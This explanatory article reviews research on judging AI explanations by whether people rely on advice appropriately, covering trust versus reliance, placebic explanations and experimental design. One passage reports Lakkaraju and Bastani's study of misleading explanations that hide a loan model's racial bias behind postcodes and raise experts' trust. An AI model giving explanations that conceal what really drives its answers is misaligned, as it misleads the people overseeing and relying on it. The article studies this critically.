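# Evaluating AI explanations by appropriate reliance instead of trust or satisfaction

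## What appropriate reliance means and how it differs from trust

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. Researchers use this standard to evaluate, among other things, the explanations that come with AI answers. By this standard, an explanation is worth having if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The older way to evaluate explanations is to ask users whether they trust the system and like the explanation.

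In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people online to judge whether hotel reviews were written by real guests or made up. Participants answered first and then saw the AI's verdict. In one version of the task, highlights marked the words that influenced the verdict most and showed how strongly and in which direction each one pushed it. The reviews came from a collection of 400 genuine ones and 400 invented by paid crowd-workers, so the researchers knew the right answers. Participants knew neither the right answers nor the AI's accuracy, which was about 86% on such reviews, so they had to decide how much weight to give each verdict.

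The highlights are an explanation. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a survey of the field, cites a definition of an explanation as the answer to a "why" question. Research on AI advice uses the word broadly, for anything that accompanies an AI's answer to account for it, such as highlighted words, similar examples or a written reason. Satisfaction is the user's rating of how good, clear or useful the explanation seemed. Reliance is following the AI's advice in the final decision. A participant could give the highlights the top rating for clarity and then follow the AI in calling a genuine review fake.

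### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

The usual distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as an attitude, a person's belief that another person or a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They treated reliance as a behaviour.

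Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance because earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, and even the vulnerable position a person ends up in after acting. They borrowed a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. A researcher who defines trust as the behaviour itself will mistake the effects of other causes, such as a heavy workload or low self-confidence, for trust.

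So trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and each can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. Schemmer and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a client doesn't trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option available. Both can happen in the hotel task. A participant who thinks little of the AI may still accept its verdict because they can't tell whether the review is genuine. Another may think highly of the AI but overrule it when it calls a review genuine, because they have stayed at the hotel and know it lacks the rooftop pool the review praises.

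In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a user may come to trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice. Trust and reliance may then rise together without depending much on whether the advice is right.

Definitions of trust still vary. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which in Lee and See's scheme would be an intention. Trust defined this way is still distinct from reliance, which is whether people act on the advice, since they may do so despite reservations about the system. Reliance is also easier to check because it leaves a record of decisions, while researchers usually have to ask people about trust, using rating scales.

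A person whose trust matches an AI's overall accuracy may still not know which of its answers to accept. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust falls short of it. A participant who believes that the AI gets about 86 reviews in 100 right has almost perfectly calibrated trust, but still has no idea whether the answer on the screen is one of the 14 it gets wrong.

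Raees and Papangelis criticize researchers for using "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. Some of the studies that Schemmer and colleagues cite use "appropriate trust" to mean following correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, which is reliance rather than trust.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Both failures are older than AI advisers. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See call such cases "misuse" and "disuse".

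A low rate of over-reliance or under-reliance means little without the other rate, because a person can avoid under-relying by accepting all of the AI's advice, or avoid over-relying by rejecting all of it. Both rates depend on discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and on acceptance tendency, which is how readily a person follows advice whether or not it is correct. An explanation that only makes the AI look competent could raise acceptance tendency without changing discrimination. Under-reliance would then fall, over-reliance would rise, and users might well report more trust.

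Schemmer and colleagues trace an older definition of appropriate reliance, from research on automation, that judges reliance by its effect on overall performance. If a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, always relying on the machine is appropriate. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) instead defines appropriate reliance case by case, as following advice when it is correct and relying on oneself when it is incorrect. By this standard, the same person over-relies in one case out of a hundred. The two definitions are compatible, because "over-reliance" in the case-by-case sense means only that the person accepted a wrong answer, not that they were foolish to accept it or could have known it was wrong.

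### Why accepting more advice is a poor goal

Much of the earlier research tried to get people to accept as much advice as possible. Studies often treated the advice as perfect, which is reasonable for a machine that does algebra. If advice is never wrong, more acceptance is always better. Schemmer and colleagues point out that AI now handles harder tasks and makes more frequent and more serious errors. They imagine a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it because the AI's advice was wrong.

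They also notice whose interests the adviser served. A financial adviser on commission wants the client to buy, and gains little if the client can tell good recommendations from bad ones. People who use an AI to improve their own decisions want to be able to tell the difference.

The remaining reason is that a person can outscore the AI only if more than half of the verdicts they reject are wrong. Someone who accepts every verdict scores the same as the AI, which is about 86 out of 100 for the hotel reviews. Suppose instead that a participant rejects 10 of the 14 wrong verdicts and, by mistake, 6 of the 86 right ones. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong verdict means giving the right one, so the score is 86 + 10 − 6 = 90. A participant who rejected 20 verdicts at random would on average lose about 17 right answers, gain about 3, and score about 72.

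If the participant who scores 90 would have scored lower alone, they show complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) argued that explanations should aim for this. It criticized earlier studies that reported better team performance from explanations because they had all used an AI significantly more accurate than both the person and the team. In such studies, people can raise their scores just by deferring to the AI more often, so the improvement is not evidence that they learned to spot its mistakes.

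Complementary performance is possible only if the person and the AI err on different cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express this as error correlation, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same items. For example, two radiologists who trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb may overlook the same tumours, and comparing their answers would not expose the mistake. A person and an AI may differ more than that. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), drawing on earlier formal work, lists possible sources of difference, which are information, objectives, models of the world and kinds of output. The guest who knows about the missing rooftop pool has different information from the AI.

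Reliance is narrower than teamwork. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses "reliance" for interactions that end with either the person's own answer or the AI's. When there are more than two options, as in naming a skin lesion, a person and an AI might exchange information and settle on a diagnosis that neither first proposed. That could count towards complementary performance, but it is not reliance on either the AI or oneself.

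### Decide, receive advice, revise

To know whether advice changed a decision, we need to know what the decision would have been without it. Psychologists who study human advice have long used the judge-advisor setting for this, in which a "judge" makes the final decision and is responsible for it, and an "advisor" supplies the advice. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. In the typical laboratory procedure they describe, participants state an opinion, receive an advisor's opinion, and then revise their own. Suppose a participant guesses that two cities are 300 km apart, hears 400 from an advisor, and settles on 330. They have moved 30% of the way towards the advice, which we can calculate only because we know their first guess.

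The same holds for a fake-or-genuine verdict. Suppose a participant's final answer and the AI's answer are both "fake". If the participant initially decided "genuine", they switched to the AI's answer. If they initially decided "fake", the AI only confirmed their decision, and we can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. The difference also matters when the final answer is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues think there is an ethical difference between an AI talking a person out of a correct answer and an AI agreeing with a mistake the person had already made.

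Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) count only cases where the person's initial decision differs from the AI's advice. In a task with two possible answers, exactly one of them is then right. When the AI is right, RAIR is the share of cases in which the person switches to its answer, and failing to switch is under-reliance. When the person is right, RSR is the share of cases in which they keep their answer, and switching is over-reliance.

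But Raees and Papangelis found as many studies using what they call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Suppose a review is genuine, but the person first says "fake", the AI also says "fake", and the person keeps that answer. Under the traditional view, this is over-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

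### A state or a degree

Papers also use "appropriate reliance" in two senses without always noticing. Sometimes it is a state that people either reach or fail to reach. Elsewhere it is a degree, something a group of users can show more or less of. Schemmer and colleagues propose separate names. "Appropriateness of reliance" is the degree, which they measure with RAIR and RSR together. They keep "appropriate reliance" for the state, and say that people reach it when performance with the AI beats both solo scores:

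P(person with AI) > max(P(person alone), P(AI alone))

A person can rely appropriately in one sense but not the other. The participant who scores 90 accepts 80 of the AI's 86 right verdicts and rejects 10 of its 14 wrong ones. They beat the AI's score of 86 and, assuming they are weaker alone, reach the state of appropriate reliance. If the AI were right 95 times in 100 and they accepted and rejected at the same rates, they would score about 92. That is better than before but below the AI's 95, so they would no longer reach the state, even though their ability to tell good advice from bad hadn't changed.

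The state of appropriate reliance is a demanding test in one respect, but Ferrario and colleagues note that a person and an AI who are both poor at a task can pass it just by doing less badly together. The degree of appropriate reliance is more informative about how an explanation affected people's behaviour, while the state is useful for judging whether the combination was worth having.

### Errors a user could detect, and errors nobody could

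The degree of appropriate reliance a person can reach depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Systematic errors follow a pattern that a person could learn, while random errors don't. Schemmer and colleagues take this distinction from Talone's (2019) dissertation about robots, *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*. Talone's participants guarded the edge of a search area in virtual reality while a robot teammate looked for target objects inside. The robot's reliability was 90% in some environments and 10% in others. A person who knows which environments are which can follow the robot where it is reliable and ignore it where it isn't, but someone who knows only its average reliability can't tell when to follow it.

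If every error is random, judging the AI's verdicts case by case can't improve performance. The best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never if it is worse. An explanation could still help someone choose between those policies, but it couldn't help them pick out the wrong verdicts, because nothing distinguishes them from the right ones.

Explanations can help people notice an AI's systematic errors. Suppose the hotel AI had learned to treat the word "husband" as a sign that a review was fake. It would highlight "husband" in review after review that it wrongly called fake, and an attentive reader might start to discount those verdicts. Lee and See make the related point that operators can come to trust a machine with a systematic fault once they have found a way to work around it.

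Most real advisers presumably make both sorts of error, and an error that looks random to one person may be obvious to another, such as the guest who knows the hotel. Accepting every correct verdict and rejecting every wrong one is therefore a theoretical limit that hardly any group of users will reach. Judging how much of the shortfall they could have avoided requires a rational benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

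## What trust and satisfaction ratings measure

Asking people whether they liked an explanation takes less work than recording their decisions on a task with known answers, but researchers who study reliance usually do both. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also collected ratings, mostly of confidence, trust, mental effort, and how useful or understandable the advice seemed.

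### The usual questionnaires

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, now a common measure of satisfaction, in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They defined satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, so a high score doesn't show that they do understand it. Users rate how strongly they agree that an explanation "has sufficient detail", "seems complete" or "is useful to my goals". The statement that an explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system comes close to describing appropriate reliance, but a user can sincerely agree with it and still accept the system's next wrong answer.

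To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI which of nine draft statements mattered for measuring satisfaction, and dropped one that many found confusing. Then eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The good explanations averaged about 43 points and the bad ones 30. The gap was large, but with so few raters it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had written the bad explanations to be sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements, and the raters never judged a polished explanation of a wrong answer.

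Trust questionnaires are older and more varied. Some suit only one kind of machine, such as a scale for robots that includes the question "Is it friendly?" Hoffman and colleagues suggest that researchers at least ask users whether they trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. In Lee and See's scheme, the first answer expresses an attitude and the second an intention, so neither measures actual reliance.

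Longer questionnaires measure trust and distrust separately. Participants in the experiment in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) filled in the Trust in Automation Scale, which has six statements about trust and five about distrust. The two scores had a correlation of −0.6, where −1 would make them exact opposites. Low trust is therefore not quite the same as distrust, which makes sense if a user can trust a system with one task and distrust it with another.

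In Hoffman and colleagues' model, good explanations satisfy users and help them understand the system, and this understanding leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They called this a hypothesis and proposed measuring each part separately, with satisfaction as only one of the measures. A researcher who reports only satisfaction is assuming that understanding, appropriate trust and better performance come with it.

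### Why a persuasive explanation earns a high rating

Suppose a participant in the hotel-review experiment rates the highlights at the end of the session. She knows whether they were easy to read, whether the marked words looked like words a fake reviewer would use, and whether the verdicts matched her own hunches, but she doesn't know which verdicts were wrong. If the highlights looked as sensible on the 14 wrong verdicts as on the 86 right ones, she has no reason to give them a lower rating for making the wrong verdicts convincing.

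Her rating could even fall when an explanation works as intended. If highlights expose a systematic error, as with the word "husband", a participant who notices it may well report trusting the AI less.

Rewording advice can change its ratings even when the substance stays the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, wrote personal-finance advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures, core reasoning and recommendation constant. The 285 American adults rated the message and its safety differently depending on the style, and they liked the planner's style best even when no label named the source. Some of the difference in ratings may be reasonable, since the styles also laid out the reasoning differently. Still, a reader who saw only the ratings might conclude that one adviser had given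 better advice than another.

Explanations also affect how accurate people think a system is. In an experiment with an image classifier, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*) found that participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. A classifier can be right for reasons that look odd to people.

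Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied explanations that make a bad model look good. An explanation can reproduce a model's answers closely and still misstate what drives them. Suppose a model refuses loans because of race, and race correlates strongly with postcode in that region. An explanation that mentions only postcodes could predict nearly every refusal without revealing the bias. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed misleading explanations of a biased model to people with expertise in the domain. According to Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, participants trusted the model almost ten times more with the misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

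The experts judged the model reasonably from the explanations they had, but those explanations left out the one fact that mattered. Their trust ratings were therefore informative about the explanations but nearly useless as evidence about the model.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation is text that looks like an explanation but carries no information about why the answer was given. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment in which psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library copier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies."

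Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same with a diet app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw how the app used those details to work out calories and nutrients, and how certain it was of its recommendation.

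The median answer to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", on a five-point scale, was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other statements about trust, the placebic and real groups had the same median, and both groups felt they understood the algorithm about equally well. Four people in each of these groups chose the salad, while nobody without an explanation did. The placebic explanations therefore seem to have affected behaviour as well as ratings, although groups of ten are too small to settle it. The mother wanted both to lose weight and to avoid salad, so the choice had no right answer and we can't call following the app over-reliance.

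Two larger experiments used tasks with right answers. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers practiced chess tactics with an AI assistant that recommended moves. Depending on the group, the assistant gave no reason, an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous") or an informative one, for example that the move "forks the king and rook". Participants then solved test puzzles alone. Those who had read informative reasons scored significantly higher than those who had read empty ones, but the three groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the practice, the assistant or the explanations. With only about 30 survey answers per group, a modest difference in ratings could have gone unnoticed.

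Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, dealt with that weakness by recruiting 189 people, 63 in each group. Participants chose the ages at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security pensions to maximize their lifetime benefits. They saw the best answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also read a placebic message, which gave no usable reason, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". Another group read a usable reason, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Everyone then did ten test cases without help.

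In the test, participants were off by an average of 2.5 years per choice after informative explanations, 3.1 after placebic ones and 2.9 after none. The difference between the informative and placebic groups was significant, but their satisfaction with the assistant was practically identical. An equivalence test, which can show that two averages lie within a chosen distance of each other, showed that their average satisfaction ratings were within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is stronger evidence of similar satisfaction than the chess experiment's failure to find a difference.

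But some of the ratings did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and found the explanations more helpful (−0.32). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that performance influenced the ratings more than the type of explanation did. This is probably because participants saw their errors after each test case and filled in the survey at the end, so they knew how well they had done when they rated statements such as that the practice "prepared me well for the test section". Satisfaction with the assistant, rated with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", was almost unrelated to error.

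Placebic explanations don't always increase satisfaction or reliance, either. Shymanski and colleagues predicted in both studies that people would find empty explanations more satisfying than none, but neither study confirmed it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser. Participants who saw plausible explanations that didn't reflect how the AI worked were less likely to follow it than those who saw no explanation. An explanation gives people something to disagree with, and participants tended to prefer their own intuitions anyway.

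The pension and chess experiments tested learning. The assistant's answers in practice were correct, so participants had no wrong advice to catch.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

Buçinca and colleagues did include wrong advice. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly for 18 meals and incorrectly for six. Its explanations were either example-based, showing four photographs of other meals that the AI treated as similar, or rule-based, listing the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. Each participant saw one kind for 12 meals and the other for the remaining 12.

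The researchers ran two experiments. The first used a proxy task, a substitute for the real decision. Researchers often use such tasks to test whether an explanation helps people understand a system. In this one, participants saw the true fat content and the explanation, and guessed what the AI would answer. Of 200 recruits, 183 passed the attention checks. In the second experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

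| | Similar meals (example-based) | Ingredient list (rule-based) |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's answer** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding for oneself** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

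People who had to decide for themselves trusted and preferred the AI when it showed ingredient lists, but they caught more of its errors when it showed similar meals. They followed 52% of its wrong recommendations with ingredient lists and 37% with similar meals. They rejected right recommendations about equally often with both, so the similar meals helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones rather than just making them warier of the AI.

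One of the errors shows why examples might help. The AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the similar meals it displayed were plates of fries. Anyone comparing the photographs could see that something was wrong. An ingredient list takes more work, because the reader has to check each item against the photograph and then judge how fatty it is. In a follow-up study in which 11 people thought aloud, one participant took a correctly named steak as a sign that the AI knew the subject, and so trusted its answer, explaining that "the AI knows more about steak fat than I do".

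Participants had the opposite preference on the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this is because people have to study an AI's explanation to guess its answer. Participants found that the ingredient lists took more effort to understand, and they preferred the similar meals. When people only have to judge the meal, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, so the extra effort matters little. The researchers suspect that a demanding explanation may even have made the AI seem more competent. Thinking aloud seems to have had the same effect as the proxy task. Eight of the 11 participants who did so preferred the similar meals, presumably because talking about the explanations forced them to pay attention.

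The result comes from only three wrong recommendations per participant for each kind of explanation, although the researchers report that repeating both experiments gave the same main findings. The 11 participants who thought aloud tended to agree more with wrong recommendations when they saw similar meals, the reverse of the larger experiment. And because participants saw the recommendation from the start, we can't tell how many of the 52% would have made the same mistake alone, especially since people without any AI got only 46% right, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

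Explanations of either kind raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and accuracy from 68% to 74%. But accepting every AI recommendation would have given 75% accuracy, so deferring to the AI more often could explain the whole gain in accuracy.

### What trust ratings do predict

Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people saw eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage, and participants could open the two documents it had used. They chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with ten statements about trust.

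People who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in this use. People with higher trust also said less often that they had based decisions on the documents (−0.29) and more often that they had used the AI's explanations (0.26). Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the experiment with the same participants and figures, so the two publications are one piece of evidence.

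Both publications give an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and acceptance, but they also give negative correlations within each of the three groups of participants. These figures can't all be right, because the groups had nearly the same average trust and acceptance. The positive figure agrees with the rest of the analysis and with one participant's comment, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", but the exact size of the correlation is less certain.

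Part of the link also comes from the questionnaire's wording. Four of the ten statements concern willingness to depend on the system, such as "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims". People who have just used most of its verdicts would naturally agree with these. Sun's thesis renames the scale "subjective reliance", arguably a better name. Since participants answered after making their decisions, using the verdicts may also have raised their trust.

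More importantly, the correlation is with acceptance of all verdicts, right and wrong. People with higher trust tended to accept more verdicts, but the correlation doesn't measure whether they were better at picking the right ones. They may have been worse, since they used the documents less. As a group, the participants discriminated fairly well, using 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

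Ratings of the explanations were more informative in that they were lower when the AI's verdict was wrong. Participants rated how useful the explanation was after each claim, and the average was 5.3 out of 7 when the verdict was right and 4.6 when it was wrong. Unlike the participant with the hotel reviews, they had documents to check the explanation against, and almost two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. Some wrote that they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. A rating can reflect the quality of an explanation when the rater has some way to check it.

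Higher helpfulness ratings didn't come with better reliance. One group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and its certainty, which is close to a placebic explanation. The others read explanations of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty and rated them more helpful (3.9 and 3.8 out of 5, against 3.3). But the groups didn't differ significantly in trust or in how often they used wrong verdicts. Trust ratings didn't change in the hotel-review experiment either.

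### Collecting ratings beside decisions

The best reason to collect ratings is that people have to be willing to use a tool before it can help them. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful test of an explained system may be how easily its intended users adopt it. They note that developers of early programs for medical diagnosis added explanations because doctors wouldn't accept a diagnosis on faith. Trust ratings are an easy way to anticipate such refusals. In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment on financial advice, trust was the strongest predictor of whether people said they would feel comfortable following the advice. But both were measured by questionnaire, and nobody had to act on the advice. Hoffman and colleagues also accept that shallow explanations may be enough to get people to adopt a system, so willingness to use it is weak evidence of how well people will use it.

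Ratings can also help explain behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants about mental effort, which helped explain why preferences reversed between their experiments. They recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance.

The timing of the questions affects trust ratings. Most trust questionnaires come once, at the end, but Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating at least some of the questions during the task, since a single surprising error can turn trust into mistrust and later explanations may restore it. Buçinca and colleagues asked about trust after every four meals. Participants should probably rate individual explanations after making a final decision, because the question could draw attention to the explanation, as thinking aloud seems to have done. Researchers should also decide whether people rate the system before or after they learn their scores. In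 the pension experiment, people who knew their errors may have been rating their own success.

It helps to ask about trust and willingness to follow advice separately, and to compare ratings after right advice with ratings after wrong advice. If an explanation gets the same score in both cases, users probably can't tell right advice from wrong. Eiband and colleagues also recommend a comparison group that reads placebic explanations. Without that group, researchers can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or just to its presence.

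A rise or fall in trust isn't evidence that people rely on an AI more or less appropriately. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, the lower trust was the better response. Equal satisfaction also doesn't show that two explanations are equally good. In the pension experiment, satisfaction was equal for "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits" and for an explanation that taught people when to file.

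## Designing the experiment

In an experiment on reliance, researchers give people decisions to make, offer them advice that is sometimes wrong, and record whether they follow it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-stage protocol, in which participants decide, see the advice and may then revise. Four used a one-stage protocol, in which participants see the advice from the start, and some of these also had a two-stage part. Twenty studies tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers made up. The average study had about 309 participants. Each of these choices can change how people use advice, regardless of the explanation.

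### A task with known answers

Participants should make the real decision rather than do a proxy task. In the meal experiments, people preferred one kind of explanation when they guessed the AI's answer and the other kind when they made the decision themselves.

The researchers also have to know the right answers, which is difficult for many decisions that matter. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. The data covered 151,461 defendants, but Green and Chen could use only those whom the courts had released, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done. After this and other exclusions, 47,141 remained. The right answers therefore come only from released defendants, who may differ from those whom judges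 find hardest to assess.

When no later outcome will show which answer was correct, researchers often use the majority opinion of experts as the correct answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of dogs. They counted an abnormality as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier had marked it. Those radiologists often disagreed, and the researchers picked images with a lot of disagreement to make the task harder. On such images, a participant can overrule the AI for good reasons and still be marked wrong. Fogliato and colleagues therefore also reported results for the abnormalities on which they expected radiologists to disagree least.

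The best tasks for testing explanations have answers that are hard to find but possible to check. Participants who can solve the task alone don't need the explanation, and if they can't check anything, it can only persuade them. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p, and anyone told this can confirm it by adding 5p to £1.05. Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, used this puzzle in an experiment on ChatGPT.

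Fake hotel reviews are harder to check. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) uses them partly because people working alone get only about 55% right, so prior skill wouldn't confound the results. But low skill causes another problem. Someone who recognizes 10 reviews in 100 and guesses the other 90 will get about 55 right, and 45 of those will be lucky guesses. When that person keeps a correct answer against wrong advice, they are mostly sticking with a guess, so relative self-reliance (RSR) would largely measure stubbornness.

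*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly ends by arguing that AI support has to match both the task and the evidence people have for evaluating the AI's output. A small pilot without AI helps check the task's difficulty. If people get nearly everything right, the advice will have few wrong first answers to correct, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) will depend on a handful of cases. If they score close to chance, they will probably switch to wrong advice about as readily as to right advice, whichever explanation they see.

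### Comparison groups

Four groups are enough to separate the main effects. One group works without AI, one gets AI advice alone, one gets advice with the explanation under test, and one gets advice with a placebic explanation, which gives no real reason for the advice. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the advice. Comparing the second and third shows the effect of adding the explanation, and comparing the third and fourth shows whether the explanation's content matters or only its presence.

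Studies often leave out one of these groups, which leaves one of the questions unanswered. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. One group had no AI, and the other five all had AI with explanations. The experiment can therefore show which way of presenting explained advice works best, but not whether people would have done better or worse with the advice alone.

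The group without AI should see the same cases as the other groups. Buçinca and colleagues could then check how often people got a meal right without a misleading suggestion. In a one-stage protocol, this is the only way to tell how much harm a wrong suggestion did.

Placebic explanations are hard to write because they should match the real ones in length and style. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) shuffled real explanations so that each case came with the explanation of a different case. This matches length and style almost perfectly, but a human reader might notice that the details don't fit and see the explanation as wrong rather than empty. An explanation that only restates the answer avoids this problem, though it will usually be shorter than a real one.

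Haduong and Smith's experiment would have benefited from a placebic group. One group saw explanations that ChatGPT wrote when asked why a review had received a particular label. ChatGPT could have been used to justify the opposite label just as well. These participants were significantly more accurate after the advice than those who saw highlighted words or no explanation. Without a placebic group, we can't tell whether they learned something from the arguments or whether having any text to read made them look at the review again.

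Researchers can put different people in each group or have the same people try several versions. Haduong and Smith did both, showing each participant one kind of explanation under all three payment schemes. Using the same people takes fewer participants and removes differences in skill, but someone who catches the AI in a silly mistake will still be suspicious of it in the next version. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly across the versions but doesn't remove it. If the differences between versions change from the first half of the session to the second, the first half is more reliable evidence.

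### Deciding first or seeing the advice first

The main reason for a two-stage protocol is that RAIR and RSR can't be computed without a first answer. Knowing what people would have predicted alone also lets researchers compare the final decisions with the best possible combination of the human and AI predictions (*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, 2024).

The drawback is that asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice. Such a request is a cognitive forcing function, meaning it interrupts quick, automatic judgement and makes people think. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these functions. In the first design, participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they clicked a button to see it. Two other designs showed the suggestion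 and explanation immediately, one of them with a warning when the AI was uncertain.

The simulated AI was correct for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table shows how well they identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forcing |
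|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. It made no difference to accuracy over all meals. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that on meals where the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and about 67% with forcing. So some of the improvement on wrong suggestions probably came from people following the AI less in general.

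Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs and reported them together. Their result is evidence that making people stop and think reduces over-reliance, but it isn't separate evidence about deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to replace, but not significantly more likely to follow its right ones.

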